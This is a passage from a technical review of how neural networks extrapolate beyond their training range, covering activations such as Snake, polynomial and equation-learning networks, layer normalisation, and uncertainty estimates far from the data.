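*Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026) gives another example of a slope problem, using the Runge function, 1/(1 + 25x²), a bell-shaped curve that fades to zero. A ReLU network trained from −1 to 1 had a mean squared error of 0.00025 inside the interval and 0.11 outside it, with test points out to ±2.5. The paper attributes the outside error to linear extrapolation, which was expected, but most of the error came from the line having the wrong slope. The curve is almost flat at x = 1, and extending its tangent from there would give a mean squared error of only about 0.0016. An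 error of 0.11 requires a slope that is wrong by about 0.4, several times the true slope of −0.07.

### When a plateau is right by luck

A network that levels off can seem to have learned a saturating target when the training data already include most of the levelling-off. Suppose the data in the settlement problem covered six years instead of two. The settlement at year six would be 95.0 mm, and a network that stayed at that value would be only 4% too low at year 10. A network that followed the tangent would predict 105 mm, which is 6% too high. So a network with either activation could give a respectable forecast without having learned anything about how soil settles.

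Tanh and sigmoid networks score well on tanh targets, probably because both the networks' outputs and the targets level off. Rocha and colleagues explain such results this way, pointing out that a flat output cannot move far from a flat target. Dakhmouche and Gorji's sigmoid networks had a mean squared error of 0.0018 on tanh x, hundreds of times lower than on the sine. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated tanh targets only when the training range was wide enough, and their range was −100 to 100. With one input, the target is within 0.5% of −1 or +1 over about 97% of that range, so the training data already includes many examples of the values the network must predict outside it.

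Levelling off can also help when the target bends only slightly. *Heavy Quarkonium Spectrum and Decay Constants from a Neural-Network-Based Holographic Model* (2026) fits the masses of particles made of a heavy quark and its antiquark, then predicts the masses of two more highly excited states. A tanh network came within 0.5% of the measured values, while a ReLU network was more than 5% too high and a SiLU network more than 8% too high. SiLU, also called Swish, grows like ReLU for large inputs, although the paper describes it as bounded. The predicted states lie just beyond the fitted ones, so the test doesn't show whether the tanh network would level off at the right mass.

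A network with a bounded activation can still predict values outside the range of its training values. Ziyin and colleagues fitted networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to 25 measurements of one person's body temperature, taken over ten days and all between 35.5 and 37.5 °C. Both the tanh and the ReLU networks predicted more than 39 °C for the point twenty days after the last measurement. The tanh network's predictions must level off eventually, but they can do so at a temperature outside the measured range.

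An experimenter can test whether a plateau is more than luck by ending the training interval while the target is still rising. If the training data for tanh x extend to x = 3, the target has already reached 0.995 at the edge, and a network only has to stay at that value to extrapolate well. At x = 1 the target is 0.76 and its slope is 0.42, so a network trained only up to that point has to rise by another 0.24 and then level off.

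## Building the target's form into the network

Far from the data, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line and a tanh network's output flattens, so neither can follow a parabola. Someone who knows that the target is a parabola, or that it repeats, can build that knowledge into the activation function, the input or the layout of the network. Each option has drawbacks, and several can fail even when the knowledge is correct, because training doesn't find the weights that would use it.

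### Activations that match the target

Xu and colleagues trained networks with tanh, cosine and x² as activation functions. The networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target. A tanh network extrapolated well on a tanh target if the training range was wide enough, but it did not extrapolate well on the other targets.

The number of layers also mattered in networks of squaring units. A network with one hidden layer of these units computes c + Σ aⱼ(wⱼx + bⱼ)², which is a parabola however many units it has. Three exact data points determine a parabola, and these networks, trained on inputs between −1 and 1, extrapolated quadratic targets well to inputs as far out as 5. Networks with three hidden layers did not extrapolate well. Each layer squares the output of the one before, so they compute polynomials of degree up to eight.

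The deeper network can still represent x² exactly, because a layer of squares can pass a value through using the identity (z + 1)² − (z − 1)² = 4z. But small errors inside the training interval can become much larger outside it. If a polynomial of degree n stays within ε of zero between −1 and 1, its value at x = 5 can be as large as ε·Tₙ(5), where Tₙ is the nth Chebyshev polynomial. T₂(5) is 49 and T₈(5) is about 46 million, so an error of 0.001 inside the interval allows an error of about 0.05 at x = 5 for the shallow network (degree 2) and about 46,000 for the deep one (degree 8).

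Cosine units were hard to train. Xu and colleagues used them only on targets with one or two inputs, and reported only the networks whose average training error was below 100% of the true values. This selection is fair because it doesn't use the test data, but it hides how often training failed.

### Why sine units are hard to train

Ziyin and colleagues say sine units are hard to train because a sine rises and falls. Adding 2π to a unit's bias leaves its output unchanged, so the loss has infinitely many minima. The frequency is a bigger obstacle than these equivalent minima, which are harmless in themselves because any of them would do.

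Suppose a single unit sin(wx) is trained to fit sin x on data spread evenly between −5π and 5π, and only w can change. The mean squared error is zero at w = 1, rises to peaks at about w = 0.72 and w = 1.29, and oscillates beyond them. Gradient descent reaches the right frequency only if it starts between those peaks. If it starts at w = 1.4, it settles near w = 1.48, where the error is 0.89, higher than the 0.5 from always predicting zero.

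More data can make this harder if it comes from a longer training interval, because the gap between the peaks shrinks in proportion to the interval's length. With an interval ten times as long, w has to start within about 3% of the true value. Xu and colleagues trained their cosine networks on cos(2πx) from −100 to 100, which is 200 periods.

### Snake

Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation called Snake, which adds a wave to a straight line:

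x + sin²(ax)/a = x − cos(2ax)/(2a) + 1/(2a)

Snake's slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative, so the function never decreases. On a standard image-classification task, networks with Snake learned about as fast and as well as ReLU networks, while networks with sine did only about as well as those with tanh.

The obstacles described above remain with Snake. Adding π/a to a unit's input raises its output by exactly π/a, which the output constant can cancel, so Snake also has infinitely many equivalent minima. Its formula still contains a cosine, so the frequency has to start close to the right value.

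The constant a roughly sets the network's frequencies at the start of training. Snake with a = 10 is the same as Snake with a = 1 if the weights and bias going into each unit are ten times larger and its output weight is ten times smaller. Ziyin and colleagues recommend values from 0.2 to about 0.56 for image classification, and usually from 5 to 50 when they expect a periodic target. In their tests on sin x + sin(4x)/4, a network with a = 1 smoothed over the faster wave as if it were noise, while one with a = 16 seemed to fit it. Choosing a therefore takes some knowledge of the target's frequencies, or a search over values of a.

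They also proved what they call a universal extrapolation theorem. For any continuous periodic function made of smooth pieces, there are Snake networks with one hidden layer that come as close to it as desired on the whole real line. The proof uses Fourier series, which write a periodic function as a sum of sines and cosines. Two Snake units facing in opposite directions cancel each other's straight lines and leave a pure wave. With a = 1, for example,

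sin x = Snake(x/2 + π/4) + Snake(−x/2 − π/4) − 1

holds for every x. A series with m frequencies takes 4m units.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, which no theorem could show for ReLU or tanh, but it does not show that training finds them. Small errors in the weights can cause large prediction errors far from the data. If the two straight lines leave a slope of 0.01 after cancelling, the prediction drifts by 1 for every 100 units of x. A small frequency error also builds up with distance. The theorem also holds for plain sine and cosine units, as Ziyin and colleagues point out, so it gives no reason to prefer Snake.

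On sin x, Snake networks learned the right frequency but got the amplitude slightly wrong. Tanh and ReLU networks could not fit the weekly island temperatures, but a network with two hidden layers of 100 Snake units and trainable values of *a* fitted them and extrapolated with the correct period.

On the body-temperature data, the Snake network's predictions stayed within the measured range. Averaged by hour, they peaked around 4 p.m. and were lowest around 4 a.m., which matches the known daily rhythm even though the data had no measurements between midnight and 8 a.m. However, Ziyin and colleagues had no test data for this task, so they could judge the predictions only by how plausible they looked.

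The Snake network was trained on a US share index up to January 2020 and had the lowest error of nine methods over the next four months. It also continued a cycle, as its design encourages, by predicting a long recession from May 2020 to around early 2022. US share prices instead reached record highs in August 2020 and kept rising through 2021.

### The replication

Belcak and Wattenhofer tested Snake on a much wider set of waves, including square waves, sawteeth, and sums and products of simpler waves. They trained each network, which had 64 hidden units, on five periods on each side of zero and tested it on the next five on each side. The table gives the mean squared errors for signals scaled between −1 and 1.

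| Network | Periodic signal | With noise in training | With a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine units | 0.209 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| x + sin x units | 5.095 | 0.399 | 0.486 |
| Snake, fixed a | 0.375 | 0.391 | 0.441 |
| Snake, trainable a | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.498 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.026 |
| Evolved period guesses | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.006 |

Snake did worse than plain sine on clean periodic signals, and training its parameter a did not help. Networks of x + sin x units had an error of 5.095, probably because their linear parts failed to cancel. A prediction between −1 and 1 can't have a squared error above 4, so some of these networks must have predicted values outside that range.

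The sine results need some caution. The figures for noise and for a trend are identical on all five error measures in the paper, and the same is true for cosine units, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The paper doesn't give the error of always predicting zero. For a sine wave of amplitude 1 that error would be 0.5, so Snake's 0.375 may be little better than predicting zero.

Belcak and Wattenhofer also found that the frequencies in Snake networks often rise during training, leaving each unit almost a straight line. The formula suggests a reason. The wave in a Snake unit has height 1/(2a), so if its frequency matches nothing in the data, it adds an error proportional to 1/a². Gradient descent can reduce that error by raising the frequency parameter a, which shrinks the wave without bringing it closer to the target.

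In the simplest test, a single Snake unit was trained to fit a Snake curve with *a* = 1, starting from a value of *a* between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a minority of runs ended at 1. The rest settled in nearby local minima, as we would expect from the calculation for a single sine unit.

The two papers also report opposite results for recurrent networks, which predict each value of a series from the values before it. Ziyin and colleagues found that Snake beat a simple recurrent network on a noisy sine wave, while Belcak and Wattenhofer found that all the recurrent networks they tested beat Snake on clean and noisy periodic signals. Belcak and Wattenhofer used far more signals and ran each model with six optimisers. Snake therefore looks useful when the wave is simple and its rough frequency is known, but there is little evidence that it can learn an unknown period.

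The best method in the table handles the period separately. Each network in a population has its own estimate p of the period and takes x mod p, the position within the current period, as input. A linear unit handles any trend. The next generation uses slightly adjusted estimates from the networks with the lowest validation error. Once p is right, the network only has to interpolate. The search was easier because it looked for periods between 0.5 and 1, the range from which the true periods came. It took only 12–15% longer than training a network with fixed Snake units.

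### Polynomial networks

To fit a target that grows like a power of x, a network can multiply its hidden values together. In a polynomial network of degree N, each hidden unit outputs the product of N ReLU units. Far from the data, each factor is either zero or a straight line, so the network is a polynomial of degree at most N there. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved this for infinitely wide networks in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*.

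They also state that a degree-two network learns any quadratic target of d inputs exactly if the training data contain d perpendicular unit vectors and their opposites. This is the quadratic counterpart of the exact-recovery result that Xu and colleagues proved for linear targets. For one input, it works as it did for lines, except that each half of the curve is a multiple of x².

The theorem can't be right as stated for two inputs. The target 2x₁x₂ is zero at all four required points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a network trained on those points would learn the zero function. Targets with products of different inputs need more data than the theorem requires.

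In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a polynomial network, which includes multiplication, nearly followed the cubic x³ + x² − 10x + 5 outside the training range, while an ordinary network continued in a straight line. The polynomial network also extrapolated x₁² + x₂² well when the training data covered all directions, but failed when both inputs were always positive in training. Wu and colleagues describe it as more flexible on cos(2x), but it can't follow a cosine indefinitely, because a non-constant polynomial eventually grows without bound.

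The main difficulty is choosing the degree. If it is too low, the network can't fit the target, and if it is too high, small errors grow as they did for the deep squaring networks. With many inputs, the number of parameters is also a problem. As *Hadamard product in deep learning* explains, this number grows exponentially with the degree for a full polynomial. Practical designs therefore factorise the coefficients to reduce it to roughly the degree, or its square, times the number of inputs.

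### Changing the input

An experimenter can change how the network receives x instead of changing the activation function. Feeding it sin x and cos x turns a sine target into an interpolation problem, but this requires knowing the period. Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) tried a binary encoding of x, which doesn't require knowing the period, in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*.

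One experiment scaled x to lie between 0 and 1 and wrote it as a binary fraction. For example, 0.8125 is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16, or 1101 followed by zeros. The first sixteen digits were the inputs to an otherwise ordinary network with five hidden layers of 512 units. For comparison, the experiment also used Fourier encoding, which replaces x with sines and cosines whose frequencies double at each step. The networks trained on values of x up to 0.7 and predicted the target for larger values.

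The table shows the median error over five seeds for two of the four waveforms tested. Predicting the average would give an error of 1. The first column is the number of periods the signal completes between 0 and 1.

| Periods | Sine, binary | Sine, Fourier | Triangle, binary | Triangle, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 22.63 | 0.018 | 0.972 | 0.285 | 1.150 |
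| 17 | 0.293 | 0.353 | 1.204 | 0.599 |

The network succeeds at 24 periods by repeating what it learned half the range away. Adding one half to x changes only the first binary digit and only the slowest sine and cosine, so a network that ignores these inputs predicts the same value at 0.8 as it learned at 0.3. When the number of periods is even, as it is here, half the range contains a whole number of periods, so the target also repeats and the copied value is exactly right.

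At 22.63 periods the copy would be out of step and have an error of 1.66. The binary network's error was 0.018, so it was doing something else, and Powell and colleagues say they don't know what. The result is striking because any test input above 0.75 has 1 for its first two binary digits, a combination that never occurs in the training data.

The method has several limits:

- Training has to extend past 0.5, or the first digit is never 1. When it stopped at 0.5, the error was 1.65, almost exactly that of the copy.
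- Predictions stop at 1. Since Powell and colleagues suggest training up to at least 0.7, the forecast can cover at most 3/7 of the length of the training range.
- It needs a lot of data. On the sine with 22.63 periods, the error was 0.62 with 1,000 samples over the whole range and fell to 0.018 with 10,000.
- Accuracy depends on the number of periods, with errors of 0.9 to 1.1 at several values near odd numbers. The user can change this number by changing the scaling, but choosing a good value requires knowing the period.

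Networks that received x directly couldn't fit even the training data, so their failure outside it is little evidence of how they extrapolate. Powell and colleagues tested only exactly periodic signals, and they acknowledge that classical methods can fit a sinusoid to such data and extend it indefinitely. Their result matters mostly because it shows how strongly the input encoding affects an ordinary network's behavior outside its training data.

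### Mixing subnetworks of different depths

Dakhmouche and Gorji made a less specific change in October 2025. Their network is a weighted sum of sigmoid subnetworks with different numbers of layers. They argue that a model extrapolates better when its parts satisfy different kinds of differential equation, and that varying the depth is a simple way to get this. These are their mean squared errors outside the training range:

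| Target | Standard network | Mixed depths |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Complicated periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The error on the sine fell by a factor of 14, while the error on tanh rose fourfold but stayed small. The table gives no spread over seeds, so it is hard to say how much of either change was due to chance.

The improvement on the sine can't continue far from the data, because each subnetwork levels off and so their sum does too. On electricity data, the new design's advantage shrank from 23% in the shortest test window to 1% in the longest. The windows were π/4, π/2, 3π/4 and π long. If the sine test used the same windows, it covered at most half a period, which is too short to show whether a network has learned to repeat a wave.

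Their theory doesn't explain the gain either. Their proposition applies to models whose parts all satisfy one fixed linear differential equation for every choice of weights. Sigmoid networks aren't such models, because with enough units they can approximate any continuous function on an interval. Still, the change is easy to make and requires no knowledge of the target, so the experiment would be worth repeating with more seeds and longer windows.

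### Networks that learn equations

*Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) introduced the equation learner, a network that contains many kinds of unit and learns which to use. Some units in each layer pass their input on unchanged, some take its sine or cosine, and some multiply two inputs. Weighted sums connect the layers, and a penalty during training favours networks with few active connections, so the trained network can be read as a formula. One multiplication unit can represent x², and one sine unit can represent sin x.

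Sahoo, Lampert and Martius extended the design to formulas with division in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018). The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) shows an example in which the network found the correct equation and could then extrapolate perfectly.

The difficulty is that several formulas may fit the data about equally well. For example,

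200(1 − cos 0.1x)

uses a single cosine unit and stays within 0.07 of x² between −3 and 3. At x = 6 it gives 34.9, close to the true 36, but by x = 62.8 it has fallen back to zero while x² has reached 3,944. With slightly noisy data, only the penalty would decide between the two, and it may well prefer the wrong one, since both are short. One response, which the review describes, is to keep several candidate equations and estimate the uncertainty of each. The spread between their forecasts then shows how much depends on the choice of equation.

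*Estimating Calabi-Yau Hypersurface and Triangulation Counts with Equation Learners* (2018) applied the method to a string theory problem, predicting the logarithm of the number of triangulations of certain geometric shapes. This logarithm rises with a whole number called h¹¹. An ordinary network underestimated it by more and more as h¹¹ rose beyond the training range. At h¹¹ = 14, the network's average prediction was 11.1 instead of 12.6, which makes the typical count almost five times too small. The equation learner extrapolated significantly better.

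### Graph networks

Xu and colleagues instead built in only the step that an ordinary network can't extrapolate. They worked with graph neural networks, whose input is a set of nodes joined by edges. The model repeatedly updates each node's values by applying a small feedforward network to each of the node's neighbours and combining the results, usually by adding them.

Consider finding the shortest path from a source node to every other node. The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm repeats one step:

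new distance of u = the smallest value, over all neighbours v, of (distance of v + length of the edge from v to u)

If the graph network combines its neighbours by taking the minimum, the small network inside it only has to add two numbers, which is a linear function that ReLU networks can extrapolate. If it adds up its neighbours instead, the small network also has to approximate the minimum, which is not linear.

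The experiments supported this reasoning. Xu and colleagues trained on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths from 1 to 5, and tested on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with edge lengths up to 10. Networks that took the minimum extrapolated well, and networks that used sums did not. The result was similar for finding the largest number of neighbours of any node, where the built-in step was a maximum.

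The network needed suitable training graphs as well as the right architecture. On the second task, errors were higher when it trained on rings, ladders or graphs in which every node has four neighbours. In a ring, for instance, every node has two neighbours, so the largest and smallest numbers of neighbours are always the same. On the shortest-path task, errors were high when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense.

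In a third experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict how bodies move under gravity. With masses and positions as inputs, it failed on masses and distances absent from its training data. It extrapolated better when they added an input for each pair of bodies: the second body's mass times the vector from the first body to the second, divided by the cube of the distance between them.

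### Did the designer supply the answer?

One could object that these networks extrapolate only because the answer was built into them, and in the gravity experiment this is nearly true. The new input is Newton's law of gravitation apart from a constant, and a body's next velocity is its current velocity plus a fixed multiple of the sum of these inputs, so the network only had to learn that multiple. Similarly, a squaring network that learns a parabola does what an ordinary least-squares fit would do.

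Every method needs some bias to extrapolate. Even a ReLU network's straight tail comes from its designer's choice of activation. It is therefore more useful to ask how much the designer supplied, and how much training had to find, than whether the designer supplied anything.

| Method | What the designer supplied | What training had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring units, one hidden layer | The target is a parabola | Three coefficients |
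| Snake | The target contains waves, and roughly how fast they are | Exact frequencies, heights and phases |
| Evolved period guesses | The period lies in a known range | The period, the shape of one cycle and the trend |
| Equation learner | A list of possible operations | Which ones to use, and the constants |
| Graph network with a minimum | The minimum, and the number of steps | The addition inside each step |
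| Gravity with the extra input | The force law | One constant |

The equation learner and the evolved period guesses leave the most for training to find, so their successes are more informative. The shortest-path result is somewhere in between, because the designer has to recognise that the problem needs a minimum, but the same network then handles larger graphs and longer edges. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right nonlinear step often takes expert knowledge or a long search over models.

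One can test whether the network itself adds anything by giving the same knowledge to a much simpler model. For a sine wave, one can try several hundred frequencies and fit the amplitude, phase and average for each by least squares. If this fit extrapolates as well as a Snake network, the assumption that the target is a wave is enough to explain the result.

Another useful test is to build in the wrong form, for example by training Snake on a parabola or a squaring network on a sine. The error inside the training range may not reveal the mistake. Xu and colleagues found that building in the right step made much less difference inside the training range than outside it, because an ordinary network can approximate the missing step wherever it has data. A few measurements from just beyond the training range are a better check on whether the form is right.

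## Bounding predictions and detecting inputs outside the training range

An experimenter who doesn't know the target's form can't build it into the network, but can still try to keep predictions from becoming extreme or to notice when no training data supports them. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne give the example of a network that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images. If the camera picks up brighter pixels than any in the training data, an extreme output could be dangerous.

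### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values separately for each input. If the layer's units compute z₁ to zₘ, it replaces each zⱼ with

(zⱼ − μ)/s

where μ is the mean of the m values and s is their standard deviation.

With one input, zⱼ is wⱼx + bⱼ. Far from the data, both zⱼ − μ and s grow in proportion to x, so their ratio approaches a constant. The three-unit ReLU network from the tail-slope example outputs 14 at x = 6 and 149 at x = 60. If we keep its weights but normalise the three zⱼ before applying ReLU, it outputs 2.20 and 2.34 at those points and approaches 2.35 as x increases.

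In a layer of m units, a normalised value cannot exceed √(m − 1) in size, which is 11.3 for 128 units. If every value passes through the normalised layer, the output is therefore bounded for any fixed weights. This bound is of little practical use, because the later weights could be enormous. A useful guarantee has to limit the output of trained networks.

### What Ziomek and colleagues proved

The proofs are for infinitely wide networks and use the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), which describes how an error at one input changes the prediction at another. They cover ReLU and similar activations, and an appendix extends the main result to GELU and Swish.

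Ziomek and colleagues prove that, for networks without layer normalisation, some finite dataset makes the output, averaged over random starting weights, grow without limit. A single training point is enough. If the only example is y = 1 at x = 1, the one-input kernel formula given earlier gives a right tail slope of 0.45.

With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, K(x, x) never exceeds some constant C, and the expected output stays bounded for every finite dataset. This is easiest to see when the normalisation directly follows the first layer's weighted sums. The kernel for one input then depends on x only through the angle arctan(x/σ), where σ is the scale of the starting biases relative to the weights. In effect, the network receives an angle between −90° and 90° instead of x. All inputs from 3 to infinity fall within the last 18 degrees for σ = 1, and within the last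 two for σ = 0.1, so the output can change only a little over that range.

The printed formula for the bound is wrong, although the conclusion holds. For n training points it gives n√(C·max|y|/λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between training points. With a single training value of 4 and the normalisation right after the first layer, λ equals C and the formula gives 2, but the trained network outputs 4 at the training point itself. The same argument, done correctly, gives

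max|y| · √(nC/λ)

Even this can be far above anything the network predicts, because λ is close to zero when two training points nearly coincide.

The proof has to take training into account because some weights fit the data while almost cancelling the normalisation. Suppose a layer computes the four values M, x, −x and −M, where M is a large constant. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is √((M² + x²)/2), which hardly changes while x is small compared with M. The next layer can undo this nearly constant division and output

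x/√(1 + x²/M²)

For M = 1,000, this is within 0.00002 of x for all x from −3 to 3. At x = 100 its value is 99.5, and its value levels off only at 1,000. A larger M raises the plateau and improves the fit, so no single bound covers all the networks that fit the data. Ziomek and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that their guarantee depends on which weights gradient descent reaches from an ordinary initialization.

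### Tests on curves, proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues tested the result on ReLU networks of ordinary size, with two hidden layers of 128 units. They used a sine, a line and a quadratic as targets, each with 100 training points and five seeds. Networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the training range in a straight line, while networks with normalisation before the first hidden layer, the last or every one soon levelled off. They report these results only as plots.

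They also trained networks to predict a measure of protein structure from nine features. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested extrapolation on larger ones. The table gives the average R² over ten seeds.

| Model | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
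| Before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The network without normalisation made more extreme predictions for the larger proteins, and its errors grew fastest with surface area. But avoiding extreme predictions can't fully explain the gain. XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, because decision trees predict constants beyond their outermost splits, yet it had the lowest score.

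In the last test, networks estimated people's ages from photographs. The training images carried four ethnicity labels, and the test images came from a fifth group labelled "Others". Over 250 seeds, R² on the new group was 0.47 with normalisation before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with it before every layer, compared with 0.68 and 0.66 on the familiar groups. Normalisation before the second layer alone did worse than either, but clearly better than no normalisation.

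### Bounded predictions can still be wrong

Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that stable extrapolation need not be correct, and that for some data it is right to continue a linear trend. On their line target, the network without normalisation correctly continued the trend. Levelling off can also reduce accuracy on a curve. For x², staying at the edge value gave a larger error than following the tangent in every test window compared earlier.

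A bounded error may also be harder to notice. Rocha and colleagues argue that when a network with many inputs falls back to a constant on unfamiliar data, its plausible mid-range value is less suspicious than a steep ramp. In the soil-settlement example, an engineer might question the ReLU network's steeply rising forecast but accept the tanh network's flat one, though both were badly wrong.

Layer normalisation therefore makes most sense when extreme outputs are costly and the experimenter has no reason to expect the trend to continue.

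### Replacing the network with a line

A simpler remedy is to stop using the network outside its training range. In *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems*, Gonzalez and Lara (2025) trained small ReLU networks to learn the friction and spring forces in oscillating systems. A simulation that uses these networks can move outside the training range, and any error there affects the rest of the motion. They found that the networks' predictions outside the range varied with the details of training and sometimes flattened unexpectedly, so they fitted a straight line to each network's predictions near each end of the range and used that line beyond it.

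On a curved target, fitting the line over a wider strip gives a less accurate slope. Suppose a network has learned x² perfectly up to x = 3. A least-squares line fitted over a strip of width d ending there has slope 6 − d, so it predicts 23.8 at x = 6 when d = 1 and 26.4 when d = 0.2. If the strip is very narrow, though, the slope depends on small wiggles in the network's fit. The line also misses the network's value at the edge by d²/6 in this example. Gonzalez and Lara describe the join as continuous, but this requires forcing the line through the edge value.

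Gonzalez and Lara's two examples suit the method well because a straight line exactly continues three of the four curves. In the van der Pol oscillator, the friction coefficient is a parabola and the spring force is linear. In the other system, a block that sticks and slips, the spring force is linear, and the friction force jumps at zero velocity and is linear on either side. The networks' average error on the stick-slip system was about a fiftieth of that of two polynomial methods, but Gonzalez and Lara kept those simulations inside the training range to avoid putting the polynomials at a disadvantage. The evidence about the straight-line extension therefore comes only from plots of the learned curves with and without it.

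Gonzalez and Lara also suggest looking at the learned curve and fitting a physically sensible formula to it, such as a quadratic for the van der Pol friction. The line is a fallback for curves that nobody recognises.

### Confident classifiers far from the data

With one input, comparing x with the smallest and largest training inputs is enough to detect extrapolation. With several inputs, checking each input's range separately misses unusual combinations, so researchers have hoped that the network's outputs would reveal unfamiliar inputs. For classifiers, the obvious output to check is the probability the network assigns to the chosen class.

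Hein and colleagues proved that this fails for ReLU networks. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Far from the data, each score changes linearly with distance along any given direction. Unless two classes have identical slopes there, one score exceeds the others by a growing margin along almost every direction, and the probability of that class tends to 1.

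With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. If that difference is 2.5x − 1, as in the right tail of the three-unit network, the probability of the leading class is 0.9985 at x = 3 and 0.9999992 at x = 6. A common correction for overconfidence divides the scores by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 10 lowers the probability at x = 6 to 0.80, but at x = 60 the probability is again 0.9999997. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because it accepts these high-confidence inputs.

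Hein and colleagues also analysed classifiers that don't behave this way, networks of bell-shaped units centred on the training points. Far from those points, all their scores approach zero, so the probabilities become nearly equal. A tanh classifier falls in between. Its scores level off, so its confidence does not approach 1, but it can still be high.

The theorem for ReLU networks requires unbounded inputs, but image pixels are bounded. For images, Hein and colleagues propose training on batches that are half real images and half noise, with a penalty for confident answers on the noise. The training also searches near each noise image for the image that gets the most confident answer, because using the noise images alone left some nearby images with confident answers. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead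 adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class outweighs the original ones far from the data.

### Error bars and the cubic task

A regression network outputs a number without a probability, so its users need a separate measure of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the measurements, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Epistemic uncertainty should grow outside the training range.

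*Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2015) uses a standard test with the target x³, 20 inputs drawn at random between −4 and 4, and noise with a standard deviation of 3. The model is a Bayesian neural network with 100 ReLU units, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. As a reference, the researchers drew 30,000 sets of weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples weights according to how well they agree with the data and the prior assumptions. The paper's faster method came much closer to this reference than variational inference, an older approximation.

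The reference shows what a Bayesian ReLU network should predict, but its error band need not contain the true curve. Each sampled network becomes a straight line far from the data, so the band there is a fan of lines. Suppose these lines all start at the true value at x = 4 and their slopes have a mean of 48, the slope of the cubic target at that point, and a standard deviation of 10. The cubic then leaves the band of three standard deviations at x = 6.1. Doubling the standard deviation of the slopes moves that point only to x = 7.8.

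The task is still in use. The software library *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) includes it in a tutorial. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) confines the noise to the interval from −2 to 2, with a standard deviation rising from 0 to 20, so that the two kinds of uncertainty appear in different places. The method's estimate followed the noise closely, and its error bands widened outside the training interval.

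An uncertainty band can widen outside the training range and still miss the true values, so widening alone is a weak test. Counting how many true values fall inside the band in several windows at increasing distance from the training range is more informative. If the errors are roughly normal, a band extending two standard deviations on either side of the prediction should contain about 95% of the true values.

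Methods with similar uncertainty bands inside the training interval can differ outside it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares four methods on a one-input curve and finds similar accuracy and uncertainty inside the training interval. One of them, conformal prediction, sets the width of its bands from the errors on held-out data. It doesn't specify how the bands should behave outside the range of those data, so its coverage inside the interval doesn't guarantee the same coverage elsewhere.

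### What the activation does to disagreement

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) popularised a simpler method, which trains several networks and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty estimate. The tail formulas determine how this spread behaves far from the data.

| Network | Members far from the data | Their disagreement |
|---|---|---|
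| ReLU, GELU | lines with different slopes | grows in proportion to distance |
| tanh, sigmoid | different plateaus | settles at a constant |
| ReLU with layer normalisation | different plateaus | settles at a constant |
| Sine units | waves that drift out of step | stays bounded |

Layer normalisation therefore has a cost for detection: it removes the growing disagreement that would have marked distant inputs.

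*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) reports the same contrast for Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and measures how much the output varies. On measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the uncertainty kept growing beyond the data for ReLU but stayed bounded for tanh. The paper attributes this to tanh levelling off.

Disagreement among ensemble members can grow outside the training range and still be much smaller than their error. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble on 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and tested it at radii outside the training range. The members' disagreement was only 9% of their error, because they all continued in straight lines in much the same direction. They had the same architecture and training data, so they made similar errors, which disagreement can't detect.

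In classification, the ReLU result reverses. The ensemble members' scores spread apart with distance, but if they favour the same class, their probabilities for that class all approach 1 and the disagreement vanishes. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested this in *Calibrated and uncertain?* on two synthetic datasets with two inputs each. Most of the data lay within 30 units of the origin, and the distant test points were 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units away. ReLU ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout gave uncertainties of about zero at both distances, however many training points they had.

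A Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its uncertainty on the distance to the training points, did become less certain. But on one dataset, the networks' confident predictions almost matched the true probabilities in the sparse outer part of the data, while the Gaussian process's predictions stayed too close to 50%.

### The chirp test

Rocha and colleagues ask whether a detector can identify which distant inputs have answers that the training data determine. Their target function is the chirp sin(x² + y²), whose ripples become narrower away from the origin. The 1,200 training points lie in a quarter ring at radii from 1 to 2.2, and the distant inputs lie at radii from 2.2 to 4.

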